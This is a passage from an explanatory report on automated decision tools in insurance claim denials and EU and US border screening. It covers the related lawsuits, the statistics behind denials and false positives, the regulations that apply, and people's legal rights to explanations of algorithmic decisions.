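- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings the company expected in this type of care when it bought naviHealth
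- the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict
- government investigations of its use of AI in this type of care

The company must also name the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. But it doesn't have to produce the model's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because magistrate judge Shannon Elkins was not persuaded that these were relevant to a contract claim. She did not decide whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

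This gives the plaintiffs access to much of the documentation an auditor would want, but they can't run the model. They may still be able to test their main claim by matching patients' projected discharge dates with the dates coverage ended, to see whether denials cluster around the projections. Some clustering would fit the company's account too, since coordinators use the tool to schedule reviews. A better test would be how often physicians extended coverage past the projected date when a patient's medical notes supported it.

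Elkins also cited the Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but a new contractor brings new staff and policies as well as software, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' theory of damages is that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had been promised. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

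The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. But the September *Scheduling Order* (2026) required the parties to propose new dates. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool, and a July *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond to the request for certification.

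### PxDx, a list of codes

PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna, appears to be conventional software, though news reports often group it with nH Predict as an example of denial by AI. According to a 2023 ProPublica investigation and Cigna's public statements, PxDx compares the diagnosis code on a bill with a list of procedures that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If the codes match, Cigna pays the bill automatically. If they don't, the bill can go to a company doctor, who signs the denial. Neither account describes fitting a model to past cases.

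ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Potter writes that the lawsuit against Cigna similarly alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If it takes even 30 seconds to open and read a patient's file, the doctors can't have read more than one file in 25.

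The speed is good evidence that the doctors didn't review most cases individually, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The codes on a bill may not match because the plan doesn't cover the test, because a clerk entered the wrong code, or because the patient had an unusual but sound reason for needing the test. A doctor would have to read the file to tell these apart. Cigna has said that PxDx reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, although the patient may still have to pay the bill.

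An expert could find PxDx's faults by reading its list of codes, but to find nH Predict's faults would have to compare its predictions with what happened to patients. The case against Cigna is also at an early stage. A *Minute Order* (2026) set deadlines of 15 October for the request to certify a class and 23 December for Cigna's response.

### What "90% of denials were reversed" means

The *Lokken* plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because, they allege, more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Even if the reversal rate is correct, it covers only the denials that patients appealed.

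Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 50 of them, and 45 of those appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%. If every reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least 45 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. The appeals don't measure errors among the other 9,950, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.45%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.95%, if they were all wrong.

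Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of all patients whose claims are denied. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would push the reversal rate above the error rate for all denials. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't understand the notice. A denial may also be reversed because the patient's doctor sent a record that was missing the first time, so the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right.

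To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, the insurer or a regulator could review a random sample of them. Suppose independent clinicians re-examine 400 of the 9,950, using the full medical records and without seeing the model's output or the original decision. They conclude that 60 were wrong, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

Probably between 11.5% and 18.5% of the unappealed denials, or about 1,140 to 1,840, were wrong. Reviewing a sample would cost far less than reviewing them all. To learn whether the model contributed to the errors, the reviewers would also need a sample of similar cases decided without it.

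In a 2022 study, the US health department's Inspector General examined a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers estimated that 13% of such denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The study wasn't about AI, and a few insurers may have improved or worsened since, but 13% is a much better guide to the share of wrongful denials than any reversal rate.

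Potter gives figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023, drawn from the health research organisation KFF. They cover prior authorisation for all kinds of care.

| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Nearly 50 million |
| Denials | 3.2 million, about 6% of decisions |
| Denials appealed | About 12% |
| Appeals that succeeded | More than 80% |

Multiplying the last two rates shows that appeals overturned about 10% of all denials, or just over 300,000. About 2.8 million denials were not appealed. The plaintiffs say that 0.2% of patients appeal, far below 12%, but they cite a KFF study of individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, so their figure shouldn't be used to describe Medicare Advantage.

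### The insurers' case for automation

Deciding 50 million requests a year at ten minutes each would take more than eight million hours, or the full-time work of over 4,000 people. Insurers approve about 94% of requests, so software that approves straightforward ones immediately could spare many patients a wait. A fixed process may also treat similar cases more consistently than thousands of reviewers.

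UnitedHealth argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending. It quotes CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, as saying that tools for managing the use of care help to "reduce inappropriate utilization". Money spent on an unnecessary nursing-home stay could pay for other care. The company also says that nH Predict helps coordinators arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves, which seems a sensible use of a forecast.

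These arguments support automatic approvals and discharge planning more than automatic denials, because a mistaken denial can leave a sick person without care, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Automating approvals can also put patients at risk. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests, staff denied more of the cases they reviewed, so an insurer should check a sample of those denials too.

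### Rules on who may refuse care

Under a rule CMS adopted in April 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, their doctor's recommendations and their clinical notes. In guidance from February 2024, CMS applied this rule to a case very like nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end coverage on that prediction alone and must check the patient's current condition. UnitedHealth's process probably complies if the company's account of it is accurate, but would not if the plaintiffs' account is.

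California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health insurers to leave any denial based on medical necessity to a physician or another qualified health professional. An insurer's software may not base its output solely on group data, and the insurer must let state regulators inspect the software. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it also applies to systems that involve no learning, such as PxDx.

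Other states, including Nebraska and Texas, have followed with narrower or stricter laws on AI denials. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the medical reviewer to examine each denial individually and use independent judgement. This is useful because a doctor who signs denials in batches could satisfy a law that only requires a doctor to make the decision. Regulators would still need records of how long reviews took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. A separate problem is that reviewers may not judge independently once they have seen a recommendation.

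These state laws leave out many patients. The Medicare Act displaces state standards for Medicare Advantage plans, which is why the *Lokken* plaintiffs lost five of their claims. Federal law also limits what states can require of employers that fund their own health plans. A Californian with an individual policy may therefore have a protection that a Californian on Medicare Advantage lacks.

State insurance regulators can demand information that a private plaintiff may not get. In 2023 NAIC, the regulators' association, issued a model bulletin that tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems and lists what regulators may request in an examination, including information about data, testing and outside suppliers. In 2026 a group of states began trying out NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires on how much an insurer uses AI, how it manages the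 risks, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. The answers can help an examiner choose which system to investigate, but the examiner still needs to review actual denials to find out whether the system works.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, seldom requires prior authorisation. Potter puts the number of reviews in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, about one for every hundred people covered. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which extends prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

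Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A healthcare provider can choose not to ask in advance, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays it. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests. To counter this, CMS plans to adjust their payments based on the quality of their work and to audit their decisions.

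The trial could produce much better evidence than lawsuits have. CMS has the claims records for all six states and can compare them with records from states outside the trial. Refusing necessary care also saves money, so a fall in spending alone wouldn't show that WISeR had succeeded. CMS would need clinicians to review a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones, and to follow what happened to the patients.

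### A homeowner's claim

In property and motor insurance, a model can make a claim harder to win without ever recommending a denial. In 2022 Black homeowners in Illinois sued State Farm, alleging that its automated fraud screening subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. Their lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. In September 2023 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed under the Fair Housing Act. State Farm disputes the allegations.

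The survey is evidence that Black and White customers had different experiences, but it can't show that a model caused the difference. The groups may have filed different kinds of claims or dealt with different staff. To separate these causes, an auditor would need the model's fraud scores, the details of each claim and the results of the investigations. A law that allows only a qualified person to deny a claim would not help these homeowners, because their complaint is about delay and extra checks, which can occur before anyone decides the claim.

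Lawyers for policyholders have started to seek this kind of evidence. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* advises them to request the data used to train an insurer's model, because the insurer's use of software designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim. The *Lokken* plaintiffs asked for nH Predict's data and were refused, but their bad-faith claim had already been dismissed. A homeowner whose bad-faith claim is still pending would have a stronger argument that the training data is relevant.

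## What happens when a model screens people at the border?

Border authorities seldom publish their screening rules or error rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from legislation and court cases. The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, is one of the better documented because a regulation sets out its steps, but it still has no launch date. In August 2026 the official website changed to say ETIAS "is currently not in operation", according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*.

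### An ETIAS application, step by step

A visa-exempt traveller will pay €20 and fill in an online form. The questions cover home address, occupation, education, criminal convictions and past travel to conflict zones, according to AARP's *5 Things to Know About ETIAS, Likely Delayed to 2027*. An authorisation will last three years or until the passport expires. Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date* reports that most applications should take minutes.

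Software first compares the answers with databases, such as the one that holds alerts on people whom the police want to arrest or whom a country has banned from entering. A database hit concerns a particular person, whose name or passport matches a record. The screening rules work differently, because they flag people who resemble a group. Article 33 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines these rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Officials build them in three stages:

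1. The European Commission defines risks to security, of illegal immigration and of epidemics. It uses statistics, such as unusual rates of overstaying in a specific group of travellers, and evidence from member states.
2. The Commission then specifies particular risks, which it must review at least every six months.
3. The ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex turns these into risk indicators. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job.

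An indicator might flag men aged 18 to 30 who live in a certain city and work in construction. It can't rely solely on sex or age, and it can't use information that reveals race, religion, disability or several other traits.

If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation. If there is a match, the Central Unit checks that it is genuine. This check can clear a traveller who merely shares a name with a wanted person, but it does little for a harmless traveller who fits a risk indicator, because she does live in the city and have the job that the indicator describes. Her application goes to the national unit of one member state, which must assess her individually. The regulation forbids the unit to refuse her automatically because of the indicator.

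A refused applicant can appeal in the country that refused her, under that country's law. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022) point out in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the national unit must state the ground for refusal but apparently need not explain it. Officials can also flag a successful applicant's authorisation so that border guards can carry out further checks, and the guards can still refuse entry.

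The EU has adopted similar profiling for short-stay visa applications, so these methods will also affect people from countries whose citizens need a visa.

### Is any part of ETIAS learned?

Article 33 does not require a learned system. Officials could read a table of overstaying rates and write every indicator by hand. They could also train a model on entry and exit records to find the combinations that best predict overstaying, then approve the results. The indicators might look the same, but in the second case they would come from a training procedure and its label, "overstayed".

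It is unclear which method officials will use. Mohay (2025), in *Algorithmic immigration control?*, expects ETIAS to use AI "in some form". Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports eu-LISA's announcement that ETIAS may use AI, and quotes the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula's warning that "all options are open". Statewatch reads an eu-LISA report as allowing AI tools alone to decide that someone is a risk. Such decisions would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that a national unit assess each flagged person.

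### Residence as a proxy for race

The regulation forbids indicators based on information that reveals race, but allows indicators based on nationality and city of residence. The board that advises Frontex on fundamental rights has warned that these can act as proxies for race or ethnic origin. Statewatch reports that the board gave the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. If an indicator flagged travellers from Detroit, and they resembled the city's residents, about four in five of them would be Black, even though the form has no question about race.

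Article 33 expressly permits nationality and residence as indicators, although Statewatch describes both as prohibited. A more plausible reading is that officials may use residence except where it reveals race. To apply that distinction, someone would have to check each indicator against population data. An auditor couldn't calculate flag rates by race from the applications and would have to estimate them from where applicants live.

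### Refusals that justify more scrutiny

The statistics behind the indicators can also mislead. One permitted source is ETIAS's own refusal rate for a group of travellers, which depends partly on how closely officials examined that group.

Suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two countries, and officials would have good reason to refuse 200 from each. They examine every application from the first country but only a random quarter of those from the second, and they spot every bad application among those they examine. They refuse 200 people from the first country (2%) and about 50 from the second (0.5%), so the first country looks four times as risky. If officials respond by examining fewer applications from the second country, the gap will look wider in the next set of figures.

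From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Staff gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove sued, arguing that the tool discriminated and created a feedback loop in which past refusals helped to keep some nationalities rated as risky. The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated work and that officials decided every case.

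The UK government withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled on it. Karaiskou and Vavoula's *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* mentions a similar case in New Zealand, where the government dropped a tool for choosing whom to deport after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students. The UK tool seems to have used written rules and lists rather than a trained model, so a risk rating can reinforce itself even without one.

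### Canada and the United States

Canada's immigration department began using a learned system to sort visitor-visa applications in 2018, starting with those from China and India, and later extended it to applicants elsewhere. The department says the system's rules come partly from a model trained on officers' past decisions. For the most straightforward applications, the system can approve the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks for security or criminal concerns. The system can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

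This design avoids automatic refusals, but it can still treat people unequally. If officers used to refuse too many applicants of a certain kind, the model will tend to send similar people to the manual queue, where they will wait longer and face more chances of a mistaken refusal. An audit would need to compare waiting times and final decisions for similar applicants, because the system itself never refuses anyone.

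In the United States, Customs and Border Protection uses its Automated Targeting System to compare travellers' details with watch-lists and with patterns that officials associate with risk. Outsiders can't tell from the public descriptions how much of this comes from trained models. The government has exempted these risk assessments from travellers' usual right to see records about themselves. Travellers who are repeatedly stopped can complain to a redress office, which can help when the cause is a shared name. The office usually won't confirm or deny that they were on a watch-list.

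### One million travellers

Even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless people if what it looks for is rare. Suppose one million people travel, 100 of them are real risks, and the system detects 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 real risks and 9,999 harmless people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
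| Harmless travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged people are real risks, or 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of travellers who are real risks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Even if the system caught all 100 real risks, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help more, raising the share to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless travellers.

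This system classifies 989,991 of the million travellers correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate. But a system that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate. An official who cleared every flagged person without opening a file would be right 99.1% of the time, but would release all 90 people the software had correctly flagged as risks.

The 90% detection rate is also generous. Authorities rarely learn whom they missed, and with so few confirmed cases they have little to train or test a model on.

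A flagged traveller in the example is about 89 times as likely to be a real risk as a traveller chosen at random. A flag is therefore still useful for deciding whose file to spend a few minutes reading, but it would be a very poor basis for refusing someone permission to travel.

### The passenger-data ruling

The EU already screens air passengers on a large scale. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking records, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The Commission gives the example of a passenger who bought a last-minute ticket in cash for a route popular with drug traffickers.

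A Belgian human rights group, Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judgment cites a Commission finding that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the people the software had flagged. That is a much better record than the 0.9% in the example, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the Commission's figure includes matches with databases of wanted people, and a hit that survived review was only a reason for the authorities to look further.

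The Court accepted that the software had helped to identify dangerous passengers. It also held that, with so many false positives, the scheme's suitability depended essentially on the human check. It set several conditions:

- The criteria must not disadvantage people of a particular race, religion or other protected group, even indirectly, and must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt.
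- Officials must review the criteria regularly and try to reduce false positives.
- Reviewers need clear and objective standards for deciding whether a hit is sound, and must keep records of their checks.
- Where the software and the reviewer disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

In *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), the lawyer Christian Thönnes objects that the Court never explained what the objective standards should be, and doubts that any could make up for such a high rate of false positives. He thinks that rate is almost certain when a scheme searches a whole population for a few criminals, and concludes that the scheme is inefficient. That conclusion seems too strong without figures for what the reviews cost and what they prevent, but the Court also didn't say how many false positives would be too many.

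### Does the ruling exclude all machine learning?

In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the judges ruled out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that are "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. They reasoned that criteria are not "pre-determined" if software can change them by itself. In paragraph 195, they added that AI can be so opaque that nobody can understand why it produced a hit. A reviewer then can't check the hit properly, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

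On a broad reading, this excludes machine learning altogether. Rotenberg (2022) comes close to that view in describing a "red line" for machine-learning techniques. The text partly supports this reading, since the Court puts "machine learning" in brackets as if it meant the same as "self-learning", and describes opacity as a feature of AI in general.

Thönnes reads the passage more narrowly, as covering only systems that can change their criteria without human involvement or are too opaque to challenge. He warns that security agencies could get around the prohibition by choosing the right kind of AI. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous but thinks it probably allows machine learning under very strict conditions.

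The readings lead to different results for three possible designs:

| Design | Paragraph 194 | Paragraph 195 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that retrains itself every night, with no one reviewing the changes | Fails | Usually fails | Unlawful on either reading |
| A large model that stays fixed until officials approve a new version | Passes on the narrow reading | Probably fails, if nobody can explain its hits | Probably unlawful on either reading |
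| A short rule that training discovered and officials then checked and adopted | Passes on the narrow reading | Passes | Unlawful only on the broad reading |

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The phrase about modifying criteria would have little purpose if the Court had meant to exclude every trained model, and most models don't update themselves in use. But a fixed model may still be unlawful, because paragraph 195 concerns whether people can understand and challenge a hit, and freezing a large model doesn't make it easier to understand.

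The dispute matters for ETIAS because officials might adopt the third design, using training to find risk indicators and then approving them. The ruling doesn't apply to ETIAS directly, because it interprets a different law, but Mohay argues that the ruling's safeguards may extend to other systems. The argument is strongest for paragraph 195, which relies on the right to a remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the Charter also binds the authorities that will run ETIAS.

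ETIAS may be even harder to justify than the passenger-data scheme, which covers only terrorism and serious crime. Member states can't use the scheme's data to combat illegal immigration, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. Combating illegal immigration is one of ETIAS's purposes, though ETIAS has its own legislation and uses its own data.

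Ligue des droits humains has another case pending before the Court, about Belgium's ETIAS law. It concerns how broadly Belgium defines a security risk and whether that definition respects the rule that authorities may use data only for specified purposes. The Court could decide the case without settling which kinds of machine learning are lawful.

### The AI Act's exemptions

Many systems that assess travellers and visa applicants count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whose main duties for such uses now start on 2 December 2027. According to Statewatch, the large EU border databases in operation before 2 August 2027 need not comply until at least 31 December 2030.

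This gives the ETIAS launch date some legal importance. A trained component that entered service in July 2027 could operate for more than three years before the Act's requirements applied to it, but one that officials added in September 2027 would not be exempt and would have to meet the general deadline. The exemption covers AI components, so launching ETIAS without AI before August 2027 would probably not exempt a model that officials added later.

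Other border exceptions have no end date. Authorities must register high-risk migration and border systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. The Act also normally requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Border authorities can do without the second person if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Travellers keep their rights under the Charter and data protection law in both cases.

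### The case for speed and secrecy

Spending ten minutes on each of a million applications would take officials about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Reading only the 10,089 flagged files would take one person about a year. The Court of Justice has accepted that automated checks speed up security controls at borders, and that authorities need to screen everyone because exempting some groups or places of origin would show dangerous people how to avoid the checks.

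Authorities make a similar argument for keeping the criteria secret. A drug courier who knew that late cash bookings attracted attention would book early and pay by card. An ETIAS applicant who knew that a certain job triggered a hit could claim a different one, and the form relies heavily on self-reported information.

Speed is a good reason to approve straightforward applications automatically, but it doesn't justify a hurried refusal. The argument for secrecy is also weaker for criteria that travellers can't easily change. They can easily change how they pay for a ticket, but not their nationality, which officials can read from the passport. And a rule can be kept from travellers without being kept from auditors and judges. Under the Court's compromise, authorities needn't reveal the criteria while they are handling a case, but they must ensure that the person understands how the criteria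 work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she, unless state security is at stake.

More human judgement wouldn't necessarily make screening fairer. Gerards points out that officials who devise profiles from experience can also rely on stereotypes, and doubts that they would make fewer errors. A secret profile that officials wrote needs outside examination as much as one that a model suggested.

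### Appealing from another country

A passenger has to know about a hit before she can challenge it. Thönnes reads the ruling as requiring authorities to notify people in some cases, but notes that the directive contains no such duty. A passenger whom police take aside at an airport may never learn whether software selected her. An ETIAS applicant who is refused will at least receive notice of the refusal and information about her right to appeal.

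Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that the remedies in ETIAS are insufficient in practice, although they look complete on paper. Applicants are usually outside the EU, may not know the language or legal system of the country that refused them, and can struggle to find or afford a lawyer. The decision may also combine data from several countries and agencies, which makes errors hard to trace.

Even working out which data protection law applies can be complicated. Mohay describes separate rules for Frontex and eu-LISA, for the national units' ordinary decisions, for some law-enforcement work and for the police agency Europol. Frontex has complained about legal uncertainty. Statewatch reports that the Commission had promised guidance for 2024 but not delivered it, and that ETIAS was increasingly at risk of lacking its data protection impact assessment and privacy notices.

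Suppose the Portuguese unit refuses a woman from Detroit because she matches a risk indicator. She would have to appeal in Portugal, under Portuguese law, perhaps for the sake of a holiday whose dates will have passed before anyone hears the case. She could apply again instead, but with the same address and job she would probably match the same indicator.

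## What can a person find out about how the decision was made?

A traveller whose ETIAS application is refused will learn the legal ground for the refusal and where to appeal. To argue her case well, she may also need to know whether a learned system was involved, what data it held about her, why it produced this result and how it treats other people. The answer to one question may not help with another. For example, she could spot a wrong occupation by looking at her data, but she could not tell from her own file whether the system flags Black travellers too often.

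The main laws each answer only some of these questions:

| What the person wants to know | EU data protection law (GDPR) | EU AI Act | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a system was used | Yes, if it decided without meaningful human involvement | Yes, for high-risk systems, but the duty to notify people starts in December 2027 | Partly: a lender must disclose a credit score it relied on |
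| What data it held | Yes, including any score | No separate right | Not in the refusal notice, though people can request their credit reports |
| Why it produced this result | Yes, if it decided without meaningful human involvement | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| How it treats other people | Normally no | No | No |

For the last question, people have to rely on audits.

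The GDPR's right to data is the broadest of these. People can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including data it generated itself, whether or not software decided anything. In the EU, the job applicant the software ranked 60th could therefore ask for her score even though nobody made a decision about her, but she would first have to suspect that the score existed.

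US job applicants mostly depend on local rules, such as New York City's requirement that employers tell candidates about a covered tool. California will add broader duties for automated decision-making technology on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The meaning of this phrase was unclear until February 2025, when the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had run an automated credit assessment and found that she couldn't afford it.

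CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her.

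The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

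A formula alone would be a poor explanation. If it had 200 weights, CK would need to know the values of all 200 inputs and do the arithmetic before she could tell which ones had mattered. A short summary is easier to understand but harder to verify, whereas with the formula, CK or someone advising her could have checked whether the company's explanation was true.

The Court's rule on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

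The Court ruled more than five years after CK first won in Austria, and few people would pursue a dispute like this for that long. Later claimants should have an easier time. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### When a person makes the final decision

The right to an explanation in CK applies only to automated decisions. An employer can avoid having to give an explanation under it if a recruiter considers the software's score and then makes her own genuine decision.

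Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain a decision it took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so the right to an explanation can apply even if a person made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who relied on a low score would have to tell the applicant so, and couldn't just say that other candidates were stronger.

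The right covers most areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring and border control. In the private insurance sector, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a model that only helps to decide claims may fall outside the list.

The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That may be too pessimistic for hiring, where employers usually say that a person makes the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, warns that the right could become a formality unless the Commission issues clear guidelines. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations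 without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It also wants explanations to be detailed enough for a person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable in August 2026, but the requirements for listed high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The delay covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the delayed part, so an employer could argue that its software isn't legally high-risk until December 2027. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) expected the Commission's final guidelines on classification by the end of the year.

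### Why a US lender said no

US lenders must give reasons for rejecting an applicant, whether or not they use software. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the federal consumer-finance regulator (CFPB), requires the lender to notify her within 30 days of a completed application and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

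CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender needn't explain how or why the factor counted against her. A notice can list "length of residence" without stating that she hadn't lived at her address long enough or how long would have been enough.

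CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not change the underlying rule or dispute what the documents had said. Lenders still have the duty, but they have less official guidance on how to meet it with a complex model. The rule covers only credit, so it doesn't require an employer to give a rejected job applicant any reasons.

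### Dividing a score among its inputs

To give the principal reasons for a low score, someone has to work out how much each input contributed to it. This is called feature attribution. Suppose an employer's model has learned the following formula, and the employer advances anyone who scores at least 6:

score = 3 × certificate + 1 × years of experience − 0.5 × months of career gap

An applicant with no certificate, five years' experience and a two-month gap scores 0 + 5 − 1 = 4, so the employer rejects her. To say which input was responsible, we need someone to compare her with. The US credit commentary accepts two comparisons, one with applicants who just pass and one with all applicants. Here is how they might look for this employer:

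| | Her points | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Career gap | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |

She falls furthest behind on the certificate when compared with applicants who just pass, but on experience when compared with all applicants, because few of them have a certificate either. Lenders may use either method under the rule, so two lenders with identical models could give the same person different principal reasons.

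With a large model, nobody can read off a formula how much each input contributed to the score, so attribution methods estimate it. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds the inputs in many different orders and, for each input, averages how much adding it changes the score. Both methods depend on choices about what to compare the case with.

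### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The bank can establish this by changing the income and running the model again, so it doesn't have to interpret or publish the model's internal numbers.

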